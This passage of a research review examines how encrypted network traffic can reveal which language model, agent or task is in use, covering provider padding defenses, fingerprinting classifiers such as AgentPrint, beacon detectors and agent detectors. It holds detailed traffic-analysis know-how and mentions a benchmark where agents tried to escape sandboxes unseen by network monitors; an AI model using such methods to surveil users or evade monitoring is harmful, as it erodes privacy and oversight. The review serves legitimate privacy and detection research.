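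In simulations, adding up to 20% more packets as fake traffic reduced accuracy by about 2% on average. Adding as many fake packets as real ones reduced it to between 12% and 39%. The fake packets were copies of real ones inserted at random positions, and an observer who trained a classifier on such traffic might do better.

### What providers have deployed

In 2024, Cloudflare began adding random padding to all streams from its AI service after Weiss and colleagues disclosed their attack on token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or started notifying providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed countermeasures that August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper doesn't name, declined to make changes or didn't reply.

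OpenAI's fix adds a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed message, and Microsoft adopted the same design. Mistral calls its version "p". According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the field is on by default in the API, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. An agent's developer could therefore remove the protection without the user knowing. *NetEcho* treats OpenAI's API as unpadded, so its experiments probably used traffic from before the change or with the field turned off.

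There was no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research when Microsoft disclosed it, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. But an observer who only records traffic leaves no evidence with the user or the provider, so such attacks could have gone unnoticed. Traffic recorded before the fixes can also still be analyzed.

All the results for the 28 models predate the fixes. The only published measurement of a deployed fix appears to be Microsoft's test of its own service, and there seems to be no independent retest from 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues published their benchmark in September 2026, but they ran the models on their own servers and left padding and batching for future work. The commercial models have also changed, so nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how well the attack works now. Repeating the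 original experiment on current services, with protections on and off, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Would these defenses hide an agent's loop?

Providers designed their countermeasures to protect the words and topic of an answer. An observer can also recognize an agent by its repeated calls, pauses while tools run, and requests that grow as the conversation gets longer. None of these studies tested the defenses on an agent, so the entries below are inferences from how each defense works.

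| Defense | Number of model calls | Pauses for tools | Size of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of answers | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Batching of tokens | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| No streaming | Visible | Visible, but harder to separate from the model's own work | Visible |
| Fake messages during answers | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Fake messages at all times, both directions | Blurred | Blurred | Partly blurred |
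| Differentially private shaping, both directions | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred |
| Constant-rate sending at all times, both directions | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The padding that providers have deployed applies only to the model's responses, so it doesn't hide the size of requests. In the benchmark of Pouryousef and colleagues, a prompt's category could be identified from the request alone 51.7% of the time, mostly because some categories had longer prompts. Request size is even more informative for an agent that resends its whole conversation. The agent's software could pad its requests, for instance by rounding each up to a multiple of 100 kB. In the worked example of 20 turns, an observer would then see only two request sizes, 100 and 200 kB, instead of a steady rise. Padding would not change the number of requests or the time between them.

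The timing and order of messages can reveal a task even without their sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and removed every feature based on packet sizes or byte counts. A classifier still identified the task in 54 to 59% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Hiding the loop would therefore require cover traffic during the quiet periods, which accounts for most of the overhead. This cover traffic would protect only the connection to the model. If the agent opens a connection to a new website every few seconds, those connections remain visible unless something else conceals them.

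## Can traffic show which model, agent or task is behind it?

In laboratory tests, classifiers using only the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted packets have correctly identified the language model about 96% of the time, the agent about 87% and the type of task about 85%. In most of these tests, the researchers chose the candidates, recorded examples of each, and marked where every recording began and ended. A real observer could also collect examples, but would seldom have a complete list of candidates or know where one task ends and the next begins.

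The server name often reveals the model provider. A traffic fingerprint could also reveal which of the provider's models is answering, which agent a customer has opened on the provider's site, or what kind of work an agent is doing.

### Why models stream at different speeds

A model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does more calculation for each token, so it usually writes more slowly. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 16 small open models running on one graphics processor. Google's Gemma took 3.1 milliseconds per token with 2 billion parameters and 9.9 with 9 billion. Meta's Llama models ranged from 2.9 milliseconds at 1 billion parameters to 7.0 at 8 billion.

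Models also differ in how steadily they produce tokens. Some kept nearly the same pace throughout, while others, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, varied much more from token to token. Hardware matters at least as much as the model. On the same machine's CPU, the gaps between tokens grew to between 20 and 140 milliseconds, so a timing fingerprint always describes a model running on particular hardware.

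These gaps also have to survive the trip across the network. Alhazbi and colleagues write the arrival time of a packet as

arrival time = tᵢ + l + εᵢ

where tᵢ is the moment the model produced the token, l the network's constant delay, and εᵢ the random part of the delay. Subtracting one arrival time from the next gives

observed gap = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The constant delay cancels out, so a distant server is no harder to fingerprint than a near one if the connection is steady. Averaging removes most of the random part too. Over n tokens the intermediate terms cancel, and the error in the average gap is only

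(εₙ − ε₁) / (n − 1)

Suppose the random delay has a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Each gap then has an error of about 7 milliseconds, enough to hide the difference between the small and large Gemma. Over an answer of 300 tokens, the error in the average gap falls to about 0.02 milliseconds. An observer can therefore measure a model's average speed precisely, but gets only a noisy measurement of how the gaps vary within an answer. This assumes that each packet holds one token, or that the observer can work out how many it holds.

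The team then tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites. They computed 36 features of packet timing and size over half-second windows and trained a neural network on them. The team reports that accuracy remained high on test recordings made on a different day, on a different network or through a VPN.

That result is less impressive than it may look, because only three websites served the ten models. Each site packages its answers differently, and the server name usually identifies the company anyway. Telling GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini is harder and more useful. All ten models have since been replaced.

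Alhazbi and colleagues had in mind checking on resellers rather than surveillance. A dishonest reseller might advertise its own advanced model but secretly pass every prompt to a well-known provider. A customer could check for this by comparing the timing of the answers with known fingerprints. An outside observer might also want to use the method when an aggregator or other intermediary hides which provider is answering.

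### What bursts reveal about a model

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues gives the most detailed account of which traffic features identify a model. Its main test used ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters each, and tested the classifier only on prompts that were not in its training data. The table shows how well the classifier did with each group of features alone and with all the other groups combined. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

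| Features | Alone | All others without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| All features together | 95.7% | |

Accuracy is 97.7% in the paper's summary but 95.7% in the detailed results for all features. Burst features, which describe runs of packets in one direction, were almost sufficient alone, and they were the only group whose removal lowered accuracy much. The total amount of data was a poor guide because it depends mostly on the question.

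The team also estimated how much information each group contains, without relying on a particular classifier. Identifying one of ten equally likely models with certainty takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The sizes of response bursts supplied about 3.02 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among 2^0.30, or about 1.2, equally likely models. The gaps between packets supplied 1.68 bits, which leaves the uncertainty of choosing among about three.

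The size of the smallest burst in a response was a very informative feature. It was practically the same every time for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this may come from the records the server uses to stream, label or end an answer. For instance, if the server puts the model's name in each message, a longer name would make the messages longer. An observer could use these differences in size while they lasted, but an operator might accidentally remove them by renaming a model.

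For this reason, the researchers say that their classifier recognizes a deployed system, meaning the model together with the software that serves it. It distinguished two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, Qwen3, with recall of 100% for one and 96.7% for the other. One of the two had received extra training in scientific reasoning. The classifier most often confused a Phi model and a Llama model, which have different architectures.

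### How well would a model's fingerprint last?

Accuracy fell only from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty. The accuracy of a simpler classifier using 35 timing and size statistics fell from 76.0% to 48.8% over the same range, so the choice of features greatly affects accuracy.

Changes in how people used the models reduced accuracy more. When Pouryousef and colleagues put extra instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The fingerprint therefore depends partly on what the model writes. An agent's answers contain a lot of code and tool calls, so a classifier trained on chat would probably do worse on them, and the observer would need training examples from agents. If the agent doesn't stream its answers, the observer has no gaps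 or small pieces to analyze.

Although the benchmark has "cloud" in its title, the researchers ran all the models on their own server with two powerful graphics processors and recorded traffic at the nearest possible point. A commercial service shares its machines among many customers, and its speed changes with the load. In the experiment on answer times described earlier, GPT-4o's time per token varied by more than a factor of two, not much less than the threefold difference between the small and large Gemma models. Carlini and Nasr's tests suggested that changes on the provider's side can also make old fingerprints useless.

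Burst sizes may remain more reliable than timing under heavy load, since they don't depend directly on speed. But padding and batching alter burst sizes, and the benchmark includes neither. A claim of 96% accuracy on today's commercial models would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

### AgentPrint and the agents inside ChatGPT

When a provider hosts an agent, an observer may see only the user's connection to the provider, and encryption hides the part of the web address that identifies the agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system built to identify the agent from the traffic on that connection.

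They studied custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that someone has given special instructions, files and tools. They chose 50 popular ones that could do more than write text, and had a program open them in a browser and submit up to 150 different prompts to each. After discarding unsuitable conversations, they had 7,311 recordings. OpenAI ran the tools on its own servers, so the recordings show the tools' effects only on the user's side.

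The traffic of different activities looked quite different:

- In a web search, one burst of activity came with the retrieval of pages and a second with the summary.
- Writing code and running it on a remote machine produced a long exchange in many steps.
- For an image, the agent first streamed a text description. The connection then went quiet, and a large burst followed as the finished image was delivered.
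- A plain conversation produced a fairly even stream.

Calls to different outside services produced different traffic patterns. A tool that draws diagrams was slow to respond, so traffic paused for a long time after the call, and then the browser made several more requests. A tool that searches scientific literature responded quickly, and a long stretch of text followed almost immediately.

AgentPrint turns such patterns into numbers by dividing each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time. If a recording lasts 90 seconds, each slice covers 50 milliseconds. For slice j and direction d, the system computes

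N_d(j) = number of packets
B_d(j) = total bytes in those packets

With two directions, this gives 2 × 2 × 1,800, or 7,200, numbers per recording. The two measures complement each other because 40 small packets of text may contain as many bytes as one large piece of an image. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence and combines them into longer ones.

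This network identified which of the 50 agents was in use, with an F1 score of 0.866 when it used all the session's traffic. That included connections to other sites whose material the browser loaded or whose links the program followed. With only the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. The network easily recognized agents with unusual outside services, but it often mixed up general-purpose agents that mostly wrote text.

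A separate classifier sorted the traffic into five behaviors: calls to outside services, analysis, images, links to other sites, and plain text. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.924, but their appendix lists 0.889 for what appears to be the same test, and they don't explain the difference. They left out web browsing because it often occurred with other behaviors. The score therefore doesn't measure how reliably an observer could recognize a web search, even though the example web search looks distinctive.

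The test was harder than real use in some ways, because the team gave similar agents identical prompts and preferred single questions to long conversations, which would have revealed more. But the team also made it easier by writing prompts to trigger each agent's special functions and discarding short conversations that used only text. A casual question to a diagram agent would produce traffic much like that from other agents.

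The recordings came from the live ChatGPT service, and Zhang and colleagues note that providers often group tokens and pad messages. These measures protect the words of an answer, but they don't hide a 20-second pause or the arrival of a large image.

### What happened when unknown agents were added?

AgentPrint's open-world test also included agents outside the 50, which the classifier had to label as unfamiliar. The F1 score fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848 with all traffic and from 0.824 to 0.812 with ChatGPT traffic alone.

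The small drop is encouraging for an observer, but unknown agents supplied only 428 recordings, less than 6% of the data. Their share of real traffic would be far larger. The paper reports that the top 50 custom GPTs had about 48 million visits in August 2024, and that all 755,297 custom GPTs had more than 172 million conversations two months later. If visits and conversations are roughly comparable, unknown agents would account for about 70% of custom GPT use. People who use ChatGPT without a custom GPT would add much more traffic from outside the known set. An F1 score averaged over 50 known agents gives little indication of how often the classifier would raise a false alarm in such traffic.

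Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer a person's occupation from the agents they use over time. They asked 49 participants to rank the agents they would use, then simulated the errors of traffic analysis. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. However, 33 of the 49 participants came from just three groups (managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers), so naming those three every time would have been right 67% of the time.

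The evidence from simulated users is somewhat better. For occupations with high exposure to language models, the method reached 73.9%, compared with about 52% for always naming the three largest groups. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) covers a related risk, that an observer could infer a simulated user's browsing style from the lengths and timing of 1,000 consecutive packets.

### Which task is a team of agents doing?

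The best evidence on whether an observer can identify the task from traffic between agent and model comes from a second experiment by Pouryousef and colleagues. They had teams of two to five agents work on ten types of task, including bargaining, database problems, bug fixing, medical questions and contract analysis. In half of the set-ups, all the agents could communicate with each other. In the other half, a central planner handed out the work and combined the results. The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and their model, not the messages among the agents.

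| Traffic used | Agents communicate freely | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, no packet sizes or byte counts | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept all runs of the same task together when they divided the data, so the classifier had to recognize the type of tasks it had not seen. The result for one agent matters in practice because a team's agents may run on different machines, and an observer may have access to only one machine.

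The fingerprint depended heavily on the team's structure. A classifier was right 83.0% of the time when trained and tested on the same structure, but 52.0% of the time when trained on one structure and tested on the other. An observer would therefore need examples from teams with the same structure, or with many different structures, and the developer could change the structure at any time.

In the best results, the most informative feature for both structures was the size of the larger bursts that agents sent to the model. This may partly reflect where the tasks came from. The medical questions, contract clauses and software problems came from three separate collections, each with its own typical length and format, so a classifier could score well by recognizing the format.

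The 54 to 59% result without any size information is therefore a safer estimate of how much the pattern of work reveals. It probably understates what a real observer could learn, since they can also use task length. Real tasks differ in length, though lengths within one type are likely to vary more than in a standard collection.

The number of runs is uncertain. Pouryousef and colleagues report 2,838 successful runs in their summary but 4,070 runs in their methods, 3,970 of them with usable recordings, and they don't explain the difference. The variety of tasks limits the evidence more than the number of runs, because the runs repeated only 150 tasks, 15 of each type.

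All the teams also used one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the researchers' own machine, and the recorded traffic never crossed an outside network. Changing the model would alter the timing and size of the messages. It is not known whether a task classifier trained with one model would work with another, and the drop to 52% with a different team structure gives some reason for doubt. If an agent runs on the user's own computer, the list of sites it visits may reveal the task more directly than its exchanges with the model.

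### Finding the start and end of a task

In the benchmark, the team split the continuous recording into interactions using the start and stop times logged by the program that ran the agents. AgentPrint assumes that the observer can notice the start of a session from a jump in traffic or from the provider's IP addresses, and that the user interacts with only one agent at a time.

Finding the boundaries between tasks would be much harder with a coding agent that someone leaves open all day. In the coding logs described earlier, some tools ran for longer than the typical 1.4-minute wait for a user's next instruction, so a two-minute pause in traffic could fall within one task or between two.

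A wrong boundary changes the classifier's input. Suppose an agent works for 90 seconds and the observer includes 30 seconds of unrelated traffic beforehand. Each of AgentPrint's 1,800 slices would then last 67 milliseconds instead of 50, and the agent's first packet would fall in slice 451 instead of slice 1. A convolutional network can tolerate some shift in position, but the longer slices and the extra traffic could both reduce accuracy.

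To recognize a team of agents, an observer also has to know which connections belong to the team. The benchmark supplies that information when it combines the agents' traffic. Two teams working at the same time behind a shared office address could look like one. Even a correct match wouldn't identify the program or person responsible. Canale and Soulis list this as a drawback of traffic analysis, along with its answers being only probabilities.

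### What a website can see that the network cannot

Agents that browse the web leave much clearer evidence with the sites they visit. On a specially built website, *Whose Agent Are You?* compared six web agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent ran 30 times with the same instructions to visit seven pages in order. Only AutoGen and Browser Use ever visited the last page. The study also recorded 30 people and three conventional web crawlers, which are programs that follow links automatically.

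The site could combine four kinds of evidence and correctly identified every visitor in the test. A network observer can see only part of that evidence. The F1 scores in the table are averages for the six agents only, calculated from each agent's published score.

| Evidence | Average F1 for the six agents | Visible to an on-path observer? |
|---|---|---|
| Times of web requests | 0.84 | Approximately |
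| TLS and HTTP/2 settings | 0.58 | TLS opening message only |
| HTTP headers | 0.66 | No |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 1.00 | No |

The published overall accuracies are 85.7% for timing, 76.7% for TLS and HTTP/2, and 82.0% for headers. They include the crawlers, which were very easy to recognize, so they overstate how well these features separate one agent from another.

In the TLS opening message, the six agents differed most clearly in the order of their preferred encryption methods, but this separated them into only two groups. AutoGen and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put ChaCha20 first, while Browser Use and Skyvern put AES-128 first. All six normally used browsers based on Chromium, which chooses the order according to whether the machine has AES hardware. The groups therefore probably reflect the computers the agents ran on, and moving an agent to another machine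 could put it in the other group.

Browser Use was easier to distinguish because it gave its third request on a connection an unusual priority. TLS encrypts this setting, which is part of HTTP/2, the protocol that carries the web requests. The researchers could read it only because they ran the site. Even with the full set of TLS and HTTP/2 features, their classifier never identified Google's agent.

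In 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers indicated different browsers, and 89% of Browser Use's requests had header combinations that a normal browser wouldn't send. The best evidence came from a script on the page that logged what each visitor did. For example, Skyvern filled in a form without pressing any keys, while the three large companies' agents typed each character.

A network observer can still see the timing of the visit, since each request produces some outgoing data. Classification by timing worked fairly well on whole visits but poorly throughout the first 30 requests, with an F1 score of around 0.3. A website receives each request separately and can time it exactly, whereas a network observer has to infer the requests from encrypted packets, and several can travel over one connection at once. The published timing scores are therefore probably the best such an observer could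 achieve on this site.

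## Can an observer tell an agent from other automated software?

Many automated programs make repeated encrypted calls with nobody at the keyboard. Installers download packages, backup jobs upload files every night, monitoring scripts report to a server every minute, and malware checks in with the people who control it. Contact with a model endpoint distinguishes an agent from most of these programs, but a chat client also contacts one, as does a script that sends a model one document after another for translation. The fingerprinting results described earlier don't show whether an observer can tell agents from other software, because most of those classifiers were only tested on telling one model, agent or task from another.

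### Behavioral twins

Canale and Soulis put the difficulty into a short formal argument. They describe what a running program p reveals as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

β(p) is the program's behavior, such as the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. ι(p) is identity, meaning any text that names the program or the services it contacts, including host names and address ranges. Two programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For any detector f that uses only behavior, it follows that

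f(a) = f(b)

If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or raises a false alarm on b.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and its practical importance depends on how common twins are. In their example, an agent polls a model over a lasting connection and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model with a package index turns the agent into an ordinary automation script with the same behavior. Although exact twins may be rare among real programs, close ones are not. For example, "npm install", which adds JavaScript packages, also runs shell commands while it downloads over TLS.

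The argument doesn't apply to programs whose behavior differs measurably. Canale and Soulis accept that real agents and automation may differ in the shape of a streamed answer, or in how soon a command follows the end of a model's reply. A detector that measured these features would still be behavioral, and could distinguish some programs that a cruder detector can't.

### The test on a Windows laptop

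Canale and Soulis wrote 12 small agents. Most of them kept a connection open to a real model service, called it every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. They added three AI components that were not agents, including a program that called a model but had no tools. Of the nine harmless workloads, three ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted a Python package index, a JavaScript package registry and a Microsoft business service. Five others were ordinary developer tasks, and the last was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited an AI-related setting.

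They compared two behavioral rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The first rule flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an open connection on the usual port for encrypted web traffic and had started a shell. The second applied the same test to any program. Agent Detector looks for signs that a program is using a model, mainly a connection to a known model service, and then checks whether the program also runs a shell. The table shows what each flagged in at least three of five runs with ordinary user rights.

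| Detector | Agents (12) | Twins (3) | Other harmless workloads (6) | AI components (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both rules flagged one other harmless workload, "npm install". On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop, because both start shells while holding encrypted connections.

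The perfect score for Agent Detector is less impressive than it looks. Two of the 12 agents triggered it in only three runs out of five, and the researchers had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. They also chose how many twins to include, which largely determined the precision of the behavioral rules. The test does show that the identity of the service could separate twins when the simple rules could not. But when the researchers hid that identity by connecting an agent to its model through an unlisted relay, Agent Detector missed the agent, while both behavioral rules caught it.

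All of these detectors ran on the computer itself, so they could see which program owned a connection and whether it had started a shell. An on-path observer can see neither. Without information about the shell, the behavioral rules would flag every program with an encrypted web connection. A network observer does have the advantage of recording continuously. Agent Detector caught an intermittent agent in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments, whereas a recording of the connection would include every call.

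The agents used invalid keys, so the commercial services returned only error messages. No model streamed a reply, and no conversation grew from one request to the next. The experiment therefore did not test whether streaming or conversation growth could distinguish an agent from its twin.

### Similar traffic, different purposes

For *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, some of which involved cyberattacks in an isolated environment. They tested 13 methods of traffic analysis on 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but a method that never raised an alarm would also have scored 90.4%. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

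Results depended on whether the attack used the network. Four of the methods detected nearly every attempt to break into a website, which involves scanning and unusual requests. They detected none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs), because that work looked much like normal coding from outside. Li and colleagues included only agents in their data, so they could not measure how often other software would look like an agent.

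Websites can separate agents from other visitors more easily. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary (2026) found that one classifier trained to recognize only humans and bots mistook 39.1% of real AI agents for humans. Classifiers trained with a third class for agents recognized them perfectly in all 30 runs. But the difference they detected came from the software controlling the browser and was "not evidence of agent reasoning", so a conventional script using the same software might well look like an agent.

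### How beacon detection works

Security teams have long looked for automated software by the regularity of its connections. Malware often contacts its controller at fixed intervals to get instructions, which is called beaconing. *MORTON* (2020), a study of malicious DNS traffic, explains that common attack tools let their users set the interval and add jitter, a random delay that makes the timing less exact.

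One way to find beacons is to compare the gaps between a computer's connections to one destination with a regular pattern. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) applied this method to company logs, using a histogram of the gaps. It worked because people's browsing is highly variable. The study also found thousands of legitimate requests with regular timing, from sources such as web pages that refresh themselves.

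RITA, a widely used open-source tool, applies two statistics to the gaps. If Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the gaps fall, then

Bowley skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

MAD = median of |gap − Q2|

Skewness is zero when the gaps spread evenly around the median gap, and approaches 1 when there is a long tail of large gaps. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical gap is from the median gap. The table shows both measures for two invented series.

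| Program | Gaps in seconds | Skewness | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring script | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 0 | 1 s |
| Agent | 2, 5, 8, 30, 200 | 0.76 | 6 s |

RITA combines such measurements into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more regular connections. It tolerates moderate jitter. In *Malware of the Day*, Active Countermeasures, the company behind RITA, shows the tool flagging a simulated beacon whose gaps varied between 22 and 30 seconds.

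A high beaconing score shows only that a program's traffic is regular. The security company Elastic warns that its rule *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* may flag programs such as Metricbeat, which sends monitoring data at regular intervals. To reduce false alarms, Elastic's beacon-detection package by default excludes processes known to behave this way. The method is based on timing, but it still depends partly on knowing which program sent the traffic.

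### Why an agent's gaps are irregular

The time between two of an agent's requests includes the model call, any tool use and, after a task is complete, the wait for the user. All three vary widely, as the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues show.

| Part of the gap | Median | One in ten exceeds | One in a hundred exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 4.9 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min |
| Tools in one turn | 0.1 s | 10.0 s | 3.2 min |
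| Wait for the user | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |

Even if an observer knew which tool an agent was using, they could not predict the gap between its requests. Claude Code's command-line tool took anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, because a command may list a folder or test a whole program. *CacheWise* (2026), another study of coding agents, likewise found that the time between an agent's requests fluctuates widely because tool times vary.

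A beacon detector would therefore probably give most working agents a low score, which doesn't help to find them because a person browsing the web gets one too. An agent that starts on a schedule could look different. If it checks an inbox every ten minutes, the first connection of each run would come at regular intervals, even though the calls within a run would not.

Beacon tools also usually count connections rather than requests. An agent that keeps reusing one connection gives them no gaps to score.

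### A test of intrusion-detection tools

Sohail's *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) tested whether standard security tools would react to an agent's calls to remote MCP servers. A program generated eleven kinds of traffic, including human browsing, routine polling, malware beacons and several patterns of MCP use. It used no language model and drew the gaps between requests from statistical distributions. It ran each kind of traffic five times for 60 seconds under each of three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a company proxy, and unencrypted.

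The tools were RITA and Suricata, which compares traffic with a library of known warning signs. Suricata, with 44,236 active rules, raised no malware alarm in any run. Its only alerts were a few general warnings about unencrypted traffic, which appeared because the generator had left out a header. RITA gave every kind of traffic a score of zero.

RITA gave both the agent traffic and the simulated malware beacons a score of zero, so the test cannot show that RITA overlooks agents in particular. Sohail interprets the agents' zeros as a real gap in detection, caused by the irregular delays of a language model. The malware runs scored zero, according to the paper, because each produced fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to calculate a score. One malware pattern sent about ten requests per second, or 600 per run, so the program must have sent many requests over each connection.

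The agent traffic may have run into the same limit. In the pattern meant to imitate a single agent, the gaps followed a lognormal distribution, which has many short gaps and a few long ones, with parameters of 1.5 and 0.5. If these are the usual logarithmic parameters, with time in seconds, the average gap was

e^(1.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 5.1 seconds

A 60-second run would then contain about 12 calls, and fewer connections if the program reused them. The irregularity was also modest, since the skewness of this distribution is about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another agent pattern sent requests at a steady machine pace and still scored zero, so irregular delays cannot explain that score.

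The lack of Suricata alerts is similarly weak evidence, because Suricata raised none on the simulated malware either. The study does support the narrower conclusion that none of the standard rules detected ordinary MCP calls, even when a proxy had decrypted them.

Sohail proposes that MCP software label its connections in the ClientHello field that lists the protocols a client can use. Network equipment could then recognize the traffic without decrypting it. This would help a company manage agents whose developers cooperate, but other developers could leave the label out.

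### Which combinations of evidence would help?

An observer can rule out most other software by combining several features of encrypted traffic, though no single feature identifies an agent. The table shows how this might work for an observer who sees the connections to both the model and the tools. The entries are inferences from how the programs work, not test results.

| Evidence | Software it helps to exclude | Software that could still match |
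|---|---|---|
| Connection to a known model endpoint | Installers, backup jobs, most monitoring scripts and malware | Chat clients, translation scripts |
| Streamed replies | Programs that download files or request complete answers | Chat clients |
| New request within a second or two of a reply | A person typing each message | Translation scripts |
| Requests that keep growing | Scripts that send unrelated documents | Long chats, scripted conversations |
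| New connections to other sites soon after a reply | Most simple chat clients and translation scripts | Programs that follow a fixed sequence of model calls and web requests |

The known endpoint is the most useful place to start because it narrows the search to software that uses a model. It also lets the observer isolate the model calls, which are the most informative traffic. Li and colleagues tested eight classifiers and found that, on average, they identified the general type of work 5.6 percentage points more accurately from the model calls alone than from all the traffic.

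Request timing helps separate agents from chat clients, because most tools an agent calls finish much faster than a person replies. A long run of requests that each leave within a second or two of the previous response is almost certainly automated. But a translation script can send requests just as quickly, so the observer also needs to look at request sizes.

If a script sends unrelated documents in random order and their sizes all differ, every order of sizes is equally likely. The chance that n requests in a row come in increasing order is

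1 / n!

If request sizes came in random order, the chance that each would be larger than the last is 1 in 720 for six requests and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the context grew in about 99% or more of the turns that followed a tool result. At 99% per step, ten successive requests would steadily increase in size in about 91% of cases (0.99⁹). Ten quick requests that did so would be strong evidence against an ordinary translation job.

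The calculation assumes that the agent resends its whole conversation and that the observer can separate one request from the next. An agent that stores its conversation on the server wouldn't show this growth, and a script that sorted its documents by size would produce the same growth. The observer should look for growth within a single user instruction, because Codex's context shrank in 31% of the turns that began with a new message from the user.

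Follow-up connections can show that something happened after the reply, but not every tool creates them. In one example from Li and colleagues, a web search by Claude Code produced mainly traffic with the model service, because that service carried out the search. The number of connections also varied with the type of work. The data imply an average of about 40 flows per run for programming and similar tasks and 219 for operating interactive applications. An observer who required many follow-up connections would therefore miss many coding agents.

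The last row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose a programmer writes a program that always searches the web, downloads five pages and asks a model to summarize them. It isn't an agent, because the model doesn't choose the actions. But an agent might choose the same steps, and it would contact the same model and sites, so an observer who identified the services still couldn't tell the two programs apart. Comparing several runs might distinguish them, since the agent would probably vary its steps when a page failed to load or a question was unusual.

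### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have tested real agents against a broad range of real automated software using only what a network observer can see. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only traffic to and from language models, and the unfamiliar samples in Zhang and colleagues' open-world test came from other agents.

A good test would record current agents doing real work, with providers' protections switched on, alongside installers, backups, monitoring programs and malware samples. It would also include chat clients, translation scripts and fixed workflows that use the same model endpoints. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognizing the endpoint rather than the agent. Researchers should also keep some programs entirely out of the training data and use them only in the final test, so that a classifier cannot score well by recognizing software it was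 trained on.

The results should list false alarms separately for each kind of program, because an average could hide the fact that a detector flags every translation script but never flags a backup job. Running the test with and without destination names would show how much traffic behavior contributes to detection. Several days of traffic would give beacon-detection tools enough connections to score. Even good results would not show that a detector could find rare agents in a large population.

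### Does a person approve each step?

None of the evidence above can show whether an agent acts alone or waits for a person to approve each step. When the agent runs on the user's own machine, the approval request and the user's click may not cross the network, so the observer sees only a longer pause before the next request.

Pauses are ambiguous because approval is only one possible cause. Zhu and colleagues compared the total time of 253,391 Codex tool calls with the tools' reported execution time. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred had at least 10 seconds of extra time. They suspect that approvals explain some of the long delays. The difference also includes starting the shell, scheduling and other overhead, and some approvals are automatic. An observer can't separate this extra time from the tool's own work, and the tools took 10 seconds or more in a tenth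 of turns.

A very short pause is somewhat more informative than a long one. If the next request leaves a tenth of a second after the model's reply, nobody had time to read and approve the action. But the user may have approved that kind of action in advance, or the action may have been too harmless to need permission. A long pause could come from a careful review, a slow test or a user who is away.

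## What do encrypted server names, VPNs and relays hide?

Contact with a known model endpoint is the best starting point for finding an agent, so hiding the destination of its traffic may protect the agent more than padding its answers. Most measures that hide a destination from one observer reveal it to another. The table describes what a customer's internet provider can see when an agent runs on the customer's laptop.

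| Measure | What the internet provider loses | What it still sees | Who gains the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS | Names in lookups | Server names, addresses, sizes, timing | The resolver's operator, if the user switches resolver |
| Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) | Server name | Address, a generic name, sizes, timing | The front server's operator, which often had it already |
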